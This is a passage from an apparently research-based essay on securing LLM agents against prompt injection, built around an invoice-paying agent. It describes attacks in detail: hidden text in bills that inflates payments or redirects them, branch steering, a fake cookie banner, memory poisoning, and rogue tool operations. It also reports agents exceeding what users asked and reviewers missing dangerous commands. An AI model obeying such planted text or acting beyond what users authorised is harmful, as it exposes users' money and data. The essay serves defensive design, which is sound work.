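The most restrictive approach is a fixed menu of actions. A customer service agent might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings, and nothing else. The model picks an option but never reads what the action returns, so text in the order database can't influence it. A reviewer can read the whole menu before the agent goes live. But the developers have to do most of the work themselves when they write the options. A menu also protects the invoice agent less than the customer service agent,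 because the invoice agent has to read the bill before it chooses. Text planted in the bill could make it choose "Pay" over "Ask Maria", though the text couldn't add an option.

A fixed list of steps lets an agent do more. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, it first commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email but not its recipient, which is already in the plan. The reviewer sees the steps and the recipient, with a blank where the body will go.

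A plan that looks harmless can still do damage, depending on what fills those blanks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a plan that tidies up a computer using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could fill the blanks so that the agent finds confidential files and moves them to a public network drive.

The list is also fixed only if ordinary software carries it out. If a language model has the list and the tools, an email it reads halfway through may lead it to make a call that isn't on the list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent with this weakness and compares it with one that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. One remedy is to permanently remove every tool the attacker could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved in Isabelle, a proof-checking system,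 that an attacker then learns nothing from the agent's messages that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway, provided each planted instruction triggers a single call. But the invoice agent has to pay bills after reading them, so it can't give up the payment tool.

### Keeping the reader away from the tools

The alternative is to have one model read outside text and another use the tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model that takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. When a task requires reading an email, the privileged model passes that job to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, and the privileged model can write an instruction such as "show $SUMMARY to Maria" without seeing what the variable contains. Ordinary software fills in the text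 when it carries out the instruction.

This works well for a summary that only Maria will read. It doesn't help if the privileged model needs the answer to decide what to do next. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the privileged model see an answer if it belongs to one of four types:

- **Integers and decimal numbers**, which can state a quantity but have no words in which to phrase a command.
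- **True or false**, which carries no more information than a 1 or a 0.
- **A choice from a list**, where the developer has checked every option in advance.

Their shopping agent relies on customer reviews, but any review could contain an attack. The quarantined model therefore turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model, which does the buying, receives only the number of reviews and the median scores. A hostile review can distort its own scores, but its wording never reaches the privileged model. In an agent that fixes software bugs, the quarantined model refers to a file by its position in a list, because a file name is text and could contain an instruction.

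Numbers aren't completely safe either, because a long series of them could encode a message. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of lists. A single integer with no upper limit could also encode a message, so the invoice company's order numbers should have a fixed number of digits if a model will read them.

Even short text can be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an agent could safely learn about outside software from a strictly formatted description, for example one with names of no more than 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is strict enough. His example is the name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which is 29 characters long and refers to a command that deletes files.

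In the design by Jacob and colleagues, a model still chooses each action after seeing the numbers, so there is no finished plan to review. The invoice company can get a finished plan by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance, with the quarantined calls as steps. The program then stores the typed answers in its variables, and no model chooses the next action.

### CaMeL's rules about where data may go

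A program with quarantined calls can still send a document to the wrong person. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found in the two-model design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly and has the quarantined model find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the program sends the document there.

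CaMeL, the system that the DeepMind researchers built, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program one operation at a time. It tags each variable with its source and who may read it. If the program calculates one value from another, the interpreter records that too, so an address extracted from the notes counts as coming from the notes.

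Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. The rules might always allow the program to read the latest email, but let it send one only to a recipient the user already trusts. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user. The quarantined model may still return the wrong address, but the program can't use it unnoticed.

Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that users who are often asked for approval will start approving everything. Strict rules also block legitimate actions. In a banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of known payees blocked the models' attempted payments to attackers, but also a legitimate first payment to someone new.

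For the invoice agent, the formats compare as follows:

| Format | Fixed in advance | What a bill can still change | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The options "Pay the next bill due", "Ask Maria" and "Stop" | Which option the agent picks | The menu |
| Fixed list of steps | The steps "read the bill, look up the order, pay" | Any detail the plan leaves blank | The steps and their blanks |
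| Program with typed quarantined calls | The steps, the conditions and the type of each missing value | Any value within its type, and therefore which branch the program takes | The program and the range of each missing value |
| Program with data-flow rules | The same program, plus a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier database | Only values that the rules accept from a bill | The program and the rules |

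### Compile-and-execute

Piet and colleagues apply this approach to websites. They call it compile-and-execute, because one program (the compiler) writes the plan and another runs it.

The work starts before anyone gives the agent a task. Each website needs a trusted interface, which is a list of named operations with the type of every input and output and a description of what each operation does. The website's owner can supply it, or the agent's developer can build one that operates the site's buttons and forms behind the scenes. For the invoice agent, the interface could be this short:

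| Operation | Input | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_new_invoices | Maximum number | ID and text of each bill | None |
| get_open_order | Order number | Supplier and price, or NONE | None |
| ask_maria | Bill ID and a reason from a list | Nothing | Puts the bill in Maria's queue |
| PAY | Supplier, amount, date | Nothing | Adds one payment to today's batch |
| close_order | Order number | Nothing | Prevents a second bill from using the order |

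When a task arrives, a language model acts as the compiler. It receives the user's request and the description of the interface, but nothing that outsiders have written. It can search the list of operations, draft a program, run it on invented data and correct mistakes any number of times, because none of this exposes the model to an attacker. Once the model finishes, the program can't change.

The company also has to keep old notes away from the compiler, because they can contain planted instructions. Dongol describes a reported attack in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, and that instruction then loaded into every later conversation.

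A deterministic interpreter then runs the program. It always takes the same steps if the website and the quarantined model return the same answers. The program can call only approved operations and quarantined models, and it can't run text as code. Without this last restriction, the program could get new code from a model and run it, which would recreate the ReAct loop.

Each time a quarantined model returns an answer, the interpreter checks it against a schema, the declared list of fields and their types. The interpreter stores answers that fit as data and rejects the rest.

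### The invoice agent's plan

Here is a complete plan, in a simple Python-like notation:

```
for bill in get_new_invoices(max = 30):
    found = quarantined_model(
        task    = "Find the order number, amount due and due date.",
        text    = bill.text,
        returns = (order: OrderNumber, amount: Euros, due: Date))
    if found is INVALID:
        ask_maria(bill.id, UNREADABLE)
    else:
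        order = get_open_order(found.order)
        if order is NONE:
            ask_maria(bill.id, NO_OPEN_ORDER)
        else:
            PAY(order.supplier, found.amount, found.due)
            close_order(found.order)
```

The types come from the PAY grammar, so an amount can't exceed €9,999.99. Before any bill arrives, a reviewer can work out what the plan could do. Each bill leads either to a question for Maria or to one payment. The plan can make at most 30 payments, worth just under €300,000 in total, and each goes to a supplier with an open order.

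Now suppose a bill for Hartmann Paper's order of €1,240 contains hidden text. It states that the amount due is €9,000, and tells the reader to pay another €5,000 to a company called Kestrel Supplies and email it the supplier list. In his discussion of the design patterns, Willison recommends assuming that an attacker who gets text into a model controls everything the model outputs afterwards. So assume that the quarantined model obeys completely:

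1. The interpreter fetches the bill and stores its text. The plan already exists, so the text can't alter it.
2. The quarantined model reads the hidden text. It has no payment tool and no email, so it can only return an answer.
3. If it adds a sentence about Kestrel Supplies, the answer no longer fits the schema. The interpreter rejects it and the bill goes to Maria.
4. An attacker who knows the schema would have the model return only the expected fields. The answer is then the correct order number, €9,000.00 and a valid date, and it passes the check.
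5. The interpreter looks up the order and finds Hartmann Paper, an approved supplier.
6. It adds PAY(Hartmann Paper, 9000.00, 2026-12-15) to the batch and closes the order.

Kestrel Supplies gets nothing, because the plan has no line that could send an email or pay a company without an order. But Hartmann Paper is about to get €7,760 too much. Every line of the plan worked as the reviewer expected, and the schema check couldn't catch the error because €9,000.00 is a valid amount.

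The model could also have corrupted the other fields. An earlier date would make the company pay sooner than it has to, and a different order number could send the money to another supplier. A fraudster could even cause a payment without hidden text, by sending an ordinary-looking bill that quotes a real order number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent collects invoices from a folder. They note that an attacker who tricks the agent into including a malicious file could have achieved the same by putting a real invoice there.

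### Limiting the damage from a wrong value

The plan is safer the less it takes from the bill. It already gets the supplier's name from the order, and the payment program gets the account number from the supplier database. A plan that copied the account number from the bill would be much more dangerous. *A2AS* (2025) describes a scenario in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

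The company could also take the amount from the order, but then it would never pay a legitimate delivery charge. As a compromise, it could add a condition that sends Maria any bill that differs from the order by more than 2%. Hidden text could then add at most €24.80 to a €1,240 order without Maria seeing the bill.

A condition only helps if the attacker can't control its result. Suppose the plan instead asked the quarantined model whether the bill looks unusual and paid if the answer was "false". Hidden text could make the model answer "false", and the program would follow a branch the reviewer had approved to pay a bill that should have gone to Maria. This is called branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded in most of its tests against a version of CaMeL without data-flow rules. The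 paper's system attaches limits to each branch before the run, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It blocked every attack in the same tests, although it doesn't check whether the condition behind the branch was true.

The quarantined model should also receive as little information as possible. Dongol notes that an attacker can make its answer depend on anything the program passes to it. If the invoice company included the order price and the 2% rule in the request, an attacker could use hidden text to tell the model to return the highest amount that wouldn't go to Maria. The plan passes on only the bill, so the attacker would have to know or guess the price.

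The reviewer reads the plan before anyone knows the payment amounts, so approving it doesn't approve each payment. The company can still have a clerk check the finished batch and sign its hash, so that the clerk's approval covers exactly those payments. Dongol shows how a looser approval can fail, using an agent that may send one message each time its user, Alice, approves a reply. Planted text makes the agent use up an approval by sending her private data, so the system then blocks the reply she wanted to send.

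### Why nobody can review "click at this point"

Many agents have no interface like the one above and instead operate a computer through its screen. Their plans contain instructions such as click(412, 630), which means clicking 412 pixels from the left and 630 from the top.

A reviewer can't tell what a click instruction would do, because its effect depends on the page, which doesn't appear on the screen until the agent is running. The same click can open a bill on one page and confirm a bank transfer on the next. This is true even though the instruction is excellent by the standards of formal language theory. Its grammar is regular, every click has exactly one written form, and a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels allows only about 2.1 million different clicks, far fewer than the 93 million payments in the PAY grammar.

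The worst outcome of a PAY line is known, but a click could do whatever the most dangerous button on any page does. CaMeL's rules don't help much with clicks. A rule can require that PAY goes to an approved supplier, but no similar rule makes sense for a click's coordinates.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, showed that an agent can still plan this kind of work in advance. A planner that never sees the screen writes a program covering the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen and finds where to click. The plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks in which the agent had typed tools. About half of a plan is fallbacks that a given run never uses, but a reviewer would still have to read them.

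Even a reviewer who read the whole plan wouldn't know what the agent would click on. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a harmless step for dismissing cookie banners, so the quarantined model found the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website.

One solution is to check what the click causes. When someone clicks "Approve" on a website, the browser sends a request to an address with data such as a loan number. Zingrillo and colleagues intercept these requests and compare them with the plan. If the site has an approved description of its operations, their system can check the operation and its values. Without one, it can only check which site the request is going to.

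### Reviewing the interface

A reviewer who approves the invoice plan relies on the interface table. If close_order also cancelled the delivery, the plan would do something different from what it appears to do. So someone also has to review the operations, including the code that carries them out.

Piet and colleagues warn against operations that do too much. A single "checkout" operation makes an online shopping plan short and easy to read, but it may set the delivery method and payment card without showing the reviewer either one. Operations can also do too little, since a wrapper around "click" is as hard to review as the click itself. The types also have to be informative. If the interface declares a field only as text, a reviewer can't tell whether it holds a price, an account number or a stranger's comment.

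Developers may want a language model to write the interface, particularly for a website that doesn't provide one. The model would then look at live pages, which may contain planted instructions. Piet and colleagues describe how an operation meant to fetch reviews could also send data to an attacker. Every later plan that used this operation would have the same flaw, even if the compiler had never seen any outside text.

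They recommend building the interface from sources that outsiders can't write to, such as the website's own code or recordings made with test accounts. Automatic analysis can check whether an operation sends any requests that its description doesn't mention, and a person can audit the operation before the compiler may use it. Doing this for many websites, and repeating it whenever they change, is still unsolved. Zingrillo and colleagues tie each approval to a hash of the site or tool description, so a changed description needs a new approval. The hash doesn't cover the code behind the description, so the owner could change that code without anyone noticing.

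For its own payment system, the invoice company has only five operations to review, and it controls the code for all of them.

### When the plan doesn't fit

A fixed plan handles only the situations for which its compiler wrote a branch. The invoice plan has a branch for an unreadable bill, but none for an offline order database. Piet and colleagues point out that letting the agent improvise at this point would bring back the ReAct loop and its risks. An attacker might also cause a failure on purpose.

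They suggest three safer responses. The program can stop and report the error. The compiler can write a new plan, using only trusted information such as an error code and the user's explanation. Or the user can explicitly allow the agent to work step by step with fewer powers, for example by letting it read but not pay. If the company chooses a new plan, someone has to review it too, and the bills go unpaid in the meantime.

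Some tasks can't be usefully planned in advance. Piet and colleagues classified every task in one large web benchmark as plannable in advance, assuming complete interfaces, but they give "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" as an example of a request that isn't. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that planning first suits long tasks such as software engineering less well, because the agent has to keep revising its approach as it learns more. The invoice company can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower task, such as "pay the bills that match an open order," which gives the compiler all the information it needs to write the plan. If the task were "do whatever our suppliers ask," whoever wrote the next email would decide the plan.

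## Setting the size limit

The invoice plan is 14 lines long, so a reviewer can read it in a few minutes. Future plans may be longer, and the company can limit them in two ways. It can limit their length, for example to thirty PAY lines per batch, which makes review by item feasible. It can also limit how many different instructions the agent could write, which review by language requires.

A short text can have far more possible versions than a long one. The line PAY(Hartmann Paper, 1240.00, 2026-12-15) has 40 characters, and the PAY grammar allows 93 million lines like it. Forty characters of free text, using only lower-case letters and spaces, would allow about 10⁵⁷. A 40-page standard contract with a single yes/no box has only two versions, and a lawyer who has read it once knows both.

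### Christiano's limit on what an overseer reads

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the earliest developed argument for limiting the number. Christiano wanted to build a capable and trustworthy system out of many copies of a careful person, each answering small questions for the others. A copy might receive what Christiano calls an attack, a message that makes it stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more copies doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one will convince them all.

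Christiano's solution is to show each copy only simple questions. The complexity of a question Q is −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that someone making up questions at random would come up with Q, so rarer questions are more complex. Christiano expected someone to find a better definition. The group of copies is safe if it can break every hard question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, and if copies that cooperate individually also cooperate as a group.

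A piece is simpler than the original question only if it reveals little about that question. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of thousands of different questions. Christiano calculates that if every question splits into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information, which roughly means that it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions.

To estimate how many questions people could test for attacks, Christiano imagines someone producing one every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week. That makes about 200,000 a year, or 2 million for a team of ten. People who deliberately look for attacks should find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions in between a few weeks and five years.

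Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These are intuitions, and even a completed search would show only that attacks are rare among random questions.

William Saunders, who wrote an analysis of Christiano's approach, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read any text and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread, much as the privileged model in Willison's design handles a variable. Saunders converted Christiano's two numbers into more familiar units:

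| Type of input | Roughly 10⁸ possibilities | Roughly 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row assumes that English is very predictable, at less than 3 bits of information per word. An attacker doesn't have to write typical English, so the second row is a safer guide.

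Saunders also objects that if the set of inputs is finite, someone could replace the overseer with a lookup table listing the overseer's response to each input. Low-bandwidth overseers therefore can't do any task that a large collection of lookup tables couldn't do. They can't use judgment that depends on seeing the whole problem. For example, they would translate badly, because no translator would see a whole sentence. Christiano accepts this loss, and hopes that the group could still reason about anything in small steps and learn to use outside experts safely.

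Christiano's reasoning for limiting what a person reads also applies to the invoice company, which wants to limit what its agent writes, because people can check a small enough set of messages in advance and a recognizer can reject everything else. The company's check is also more reliable than a test on people, because the payment program is predictable, while a person might resist an argument one day and fall for it the next.

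But the company can't rely on random samples, because an attacker who controls the agent will pick the most harmful instruction available. The company has to review every instruction, one at a time or in classes. The lookup table is then no longer an objection, because the company wants a table with a verdict for every possible payment.

Christiano's original concern also applies to the clerk who approves payments. A fixed sentence with a supplier, an amount and a date leaves an attacker almost no room for a persuasive argument.

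### Counting the invoice agent's instructions

Suppose the company gives its agent five actions: pay, hold a payment, dispute a bill, request a refund and ask Maria. Each one takes a supplier, an amount and a date. To keep the number down, the company allows only multiples of €500 up to €10,000, and a clerk settles the remainders at the end of the month. With 200 suppliers, 20 amounts and 30 dates, the agent can write

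5 × 200 × 20 × 30 = 600,000 different instructions.

Checking all 600,000 instructions at 30 seconds each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Each new supplier would add 3,000 instructions and 25 hours of checking.

Plans with several steps would take much longer to review, because each step multiplies the number of possible plans by 600,000. There are 600,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, possible three-step plans. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, one reviewer would need about a trillion years to review them all.

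The company can avoid most of this work by sorting the instructions into cases. Suppose it divides suppliers into four classes and amounts into three bands, and doesn't mind which of the thirty dates the agent chooses. That leaves 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cases, which take half an hour at the same speed. The 12 cases for the "pay" action might look like this:

| Supplier | Up to €500 | €500.01 to €2,500 | Above €2,500 |
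|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Allow | Allow | Clerk approves |
| New this year | Allow | Clerk approves | Maria approves |
| Bank account changed in the past 30 days | Maria approves | Maria approves | Forbid |
| In a dispute with the company | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

Half an hour is probably too short, because people will disagree about some of the cases. But discussing each one for an hour would still take only about a week and a half.

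The table works only if the same verdict suits every instruction in a case. The reviewer should therefore judge each case by the largest amount in the band and the riskiest supplier in the class. Every instruction must also fit exactly one case. A new supplier whose bank account changed last week fits two rows, so the company needs a rule such as "use the lower row". A program should look up the supplier's class in the company's records, because an agent that could call any supplier "established" could choose its own verdict.

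With this table, the company no longer needs to restrict payments to multiples of €500. If the agent can pay any amount up to €9,999.99, it can write 30 billion different instructions, but they still fall into the same 60 cases. Grouping therefore lets the company use a more expressive language without making the review longer.

Plans are still hard to check fully. Two-step plans have 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of cases, which would take 30 hours to check, and three-step plans have 216,000, which would take 1,800 hours. For longer plans, the company needs a limit on the whole plan, such as a maximum total per day, because steps that are acceptable one at a time can be harmful together.

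Bringing back the 140-character note would create far too many instructions to review. Even if the note could use only 26 letters and a space, there would be 27¹⁴⁰ possible notes, which would multiply the number of instructions by about 10²⁰⁰. Replacing the note with the list of four fixed reasons leaves 240 cases, which take two hours to review.

All these times are for a reviewer who can judge each case in 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is reasonable for payments but far too short for programs like the Goldbach search.

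### How much code a reviewer can read

Most of the evidence on length comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before adding them to a project. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, report an experiment with 50 participants, most of them professional developers. Each participant reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor, in which the researchers had planted errors. The speeds in this table come from dividing the number of lines by the average time:

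| Change | Lines | Average time | Lines per hour | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new feature | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59% |
| Improved search function | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35% |
| Reorganised code, much of it only moved | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 35% |

Some errors were harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared errors of one type, in which two values are in the wrong order. Reviewers found the error of this type in the small change 76% of the time. They found a similar one in the 490-line change only 36% of the time, even when it was the first large change they saw.

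The small change always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Baum and colleagues also can't tell whether the reviewers were overloaded or just tried less hard. The two large changes suggest that line counts are a crude measure, because the longer one took less time to review and reviewers found the same share of errors in both.

A better-known recommendation comes from a study at Cisco, the network equipment company. Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that 50 developers had reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews over ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends a limit of 200 lines, an absolute maximum of 400, and a reading speed below 500 lines an hour. According to a summary on the blog mikeconley.ca, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found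 fewer errors per line than average in 87% of cases, and reviews became much less effective after about an hour.

The study used Smart Bear's own review software, and nobody knew how many errors the code contained. A fast review that found few errors may have been careless, or the code may have been good. Baum and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors, but they tested only three changes. Neither study shows that anything special happens at 200 or 400 lines. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that most open-source projects have no fixed maximum, and quotes a developer from an earlier survey who couldn't review more than 50 lines well.

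Spreading a change over more files also seems to weaken review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 changes that each affected at least two files. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would get any review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, were more likely to miss a security flaw when a change affected more directories.

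But Rahman and colleagues found that the smallest changes weren't the safest. They checked whether the next change to each file fixed a bug, which would suggest that the earlier review had missed something. The next change was a bug fix for more than 60% of files in changes affecting two or three files, 35% in changes affecting ten, and more than 59% in changes affecting twenty or more. They suggest that reviewers of very small changes may lack the context to judge them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) makes the related point that understanding a change depends on knowledge the change doesn't contain. Size explained little of the overall variation, and the next bug fix may be unrelated to the earlier change, so these figures are weak evidence for any particular size.

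The invoice company's batch of thirty payments is about as long as the small change in the experiment. A PAY line is much easier to read than a line of code, but the clerk also has to compare it with a bill. If that takes a minute, the clerk can check sixty payments in an hour. The company should base its limit on how long the comparison takes, and lower it if clerks miss errors planted in trial batches.

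### Whether long instruction files help

A length limit also has to leave room for what the agent needs to know. Instruction files for coding agents are the best place to look for evidence, because many projects have them and researchers can run the same task with and without one.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that the average length of instruction files ranged from 106 lines for GEMINI.md to 310 for GitHub Copilot, with CLAUDE.md at 287. These averages don't show how much the files grow. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39.

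Chakrabarti thinks that files grow because people forget why they added an instruction and are afraid to remove it. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take 2³⁹ trials, or about 550 billion. So people tend to leave existing instructions in place until someone rewrites most of the file. These rewrites account for 67% of the instructions that disappear. Afterwards the files grow again, faster than before.

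The proposed remedy is to add a comment to each instruction explaining why it is there, and to remove the comments before the agent reads the file. Chakrabarti tested this in simulations in which AI models maintained the instructions and the smallest adequate set was known. After 51 rounds, files without comments had about three times as many instructions as they needed, while files with comments had 1.4% more than they needed. Both versions met the same share of the hidden requirements. The company could use this method for its own prompt and apply the limit only to the text that reaches the agent.

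There is little evidence that longer files help agents complete tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from projects whose instruction files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Files written by the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could be due to chance. Files written by AI models slightly lowered it and raised costs by more than 20%. File length made no significant difference.

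The files did influence the agents, which used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that files should contain only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual coding conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with two agents. With only 17 tasks, however, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time. Khatri found that the agents' near misses came from programming mistakes, not from a lack of information that the file could have provided. A short warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes did seem useful, since one of the agents then ran the full set less often and finished about a quarter sooner.

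Evidence conflicts on whether instruction files make agents cheaper to run. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which agents with an instruction file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that files made agents more expensive. A file may lower the cost by keeping an agent from wasting time, or raise it by adding work.

Length may not affect obedience much either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* describes 1,650 sessions in which an agent had to put a certain comment at the start of every function (a self-contained piece of code). Lengthening the instruction file from 25 lines to 500 had no detectable effect on how often the agent complied, but the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. The sessions tested one very simple instruction surrounded by filler, so the result doesn't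 show that agents can follow 500 lines of real rules.

These experiments used models several versions old and tested programming, not payments. They still suggest that a company can shorten its instruction files without losing much, as long as it keeps the few facts the agent couldn't work out alone. The main benefit of a shorter file is that someone can review it properly.

### How people get around a limit by accident

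A size limit can fail even when everyone is trying to follow it, most easily when a file refers to another file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 26.8% of instruction files list other documents, links or references. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a line such as "@AGENTS.md" loads a second file, and instruction files in subfolders load when the agent works there. A 50-line file can therefore bring in hundreds of lines that nobody counted toward the limit.

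An agent may read more than the project's instruction file, even if that file refers to nothing else. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine a user's personal instruction file with the project's file in one message. Claude Code also adds a sentence telling the model to follow the instructions exactly as written. Someone who reviews only the project's file misses both the personal file and that sentence, so the size limit should apply to the largest combination of texts that the agent could load.

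A size limit can encourage abbreviations, which are hard to spot. If the invoice company limits its prompt to 100 words, an employee might replace three paragraphs with "Apply the usual Q4 rules." The reviewer then has to know the Q4 rules, and the agent may have to guess them. The company can allow abbreviations that its software expands and apply the limit to the expanded text.

A minimum readability score wouldn't solve this. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues compared such scores with one person's ratings of 100 files and found only a weak correlation (0.19). The formula uses syllable counts and sentence length, so "Apply the usual Q4 rules" would score as easy to read.

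The third way is to split the work. If each batch can contain 30 payments, an agent with 300 bills will submit ten batches. Every batch is within the limit, but the clerk still has to read 300 lines. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, so the tenth batch may get much less attention than the first. The company should also limit how many payments each clerk reviews in a day.

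Splitting can also hide the size of a payment. If a supplier sends a bill for €18,000, the agent might write two PAY lines of €9,000 each, because the format allows nothing larger. A clerk who sees them in separate batches may approve both without realising that they belong together. The program should add up all payments for the same order, compare the total with the limit, and show both lines on one screen.

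## How much human reviewers catch

A limit of thirty payments gives the clerk time to read each one, but the clerk also has to notice when a payment is wrong. Researchers have measured how well people notice bad requests by planting them among ordinary ones and counting how many of the bad ones people approve. Most of these experiments used computer commands or English descriptions of an action, so they are only indirect evidence about a format like PAY.

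### One dangerous prompt in a long session

The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code had normally asked users for permission before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that judges each action) allows or blocks the command instead.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text had changed.

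The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so a company that used both would have stopped 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some testers may have been less careful from the start, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. The 17% is more worrying for the invoice company. Short batches may keep the clerk fresh, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

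Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. A week later it made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a clerk who handles the company's money. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

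The clerk's job also differs from that of a tester, who could recognise the danger from the command itself. A payment of €9,000 to Hartmann Paper looks normal until the clerk compares it with a bill for €1,240.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in a hundred were dangerous, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Their settings are better evidence of how carefully they review. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

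Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. People do catch some of these actions, since some of the 52 were in the test only because an employee had refused them. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably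 a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A model of the tired reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they go on, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. The share of dangerous requests that a reviewer catches, after already handling n requests, is

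r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, half of the dangerous requests after 50, and one in five after 65.

Turan combined this curve with a language model's risk scores for 125 actions by coding agents. Actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer and the rest run automatically. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run unchecked, while a low one wears the reviewer out. The safest setting lies in between:

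| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
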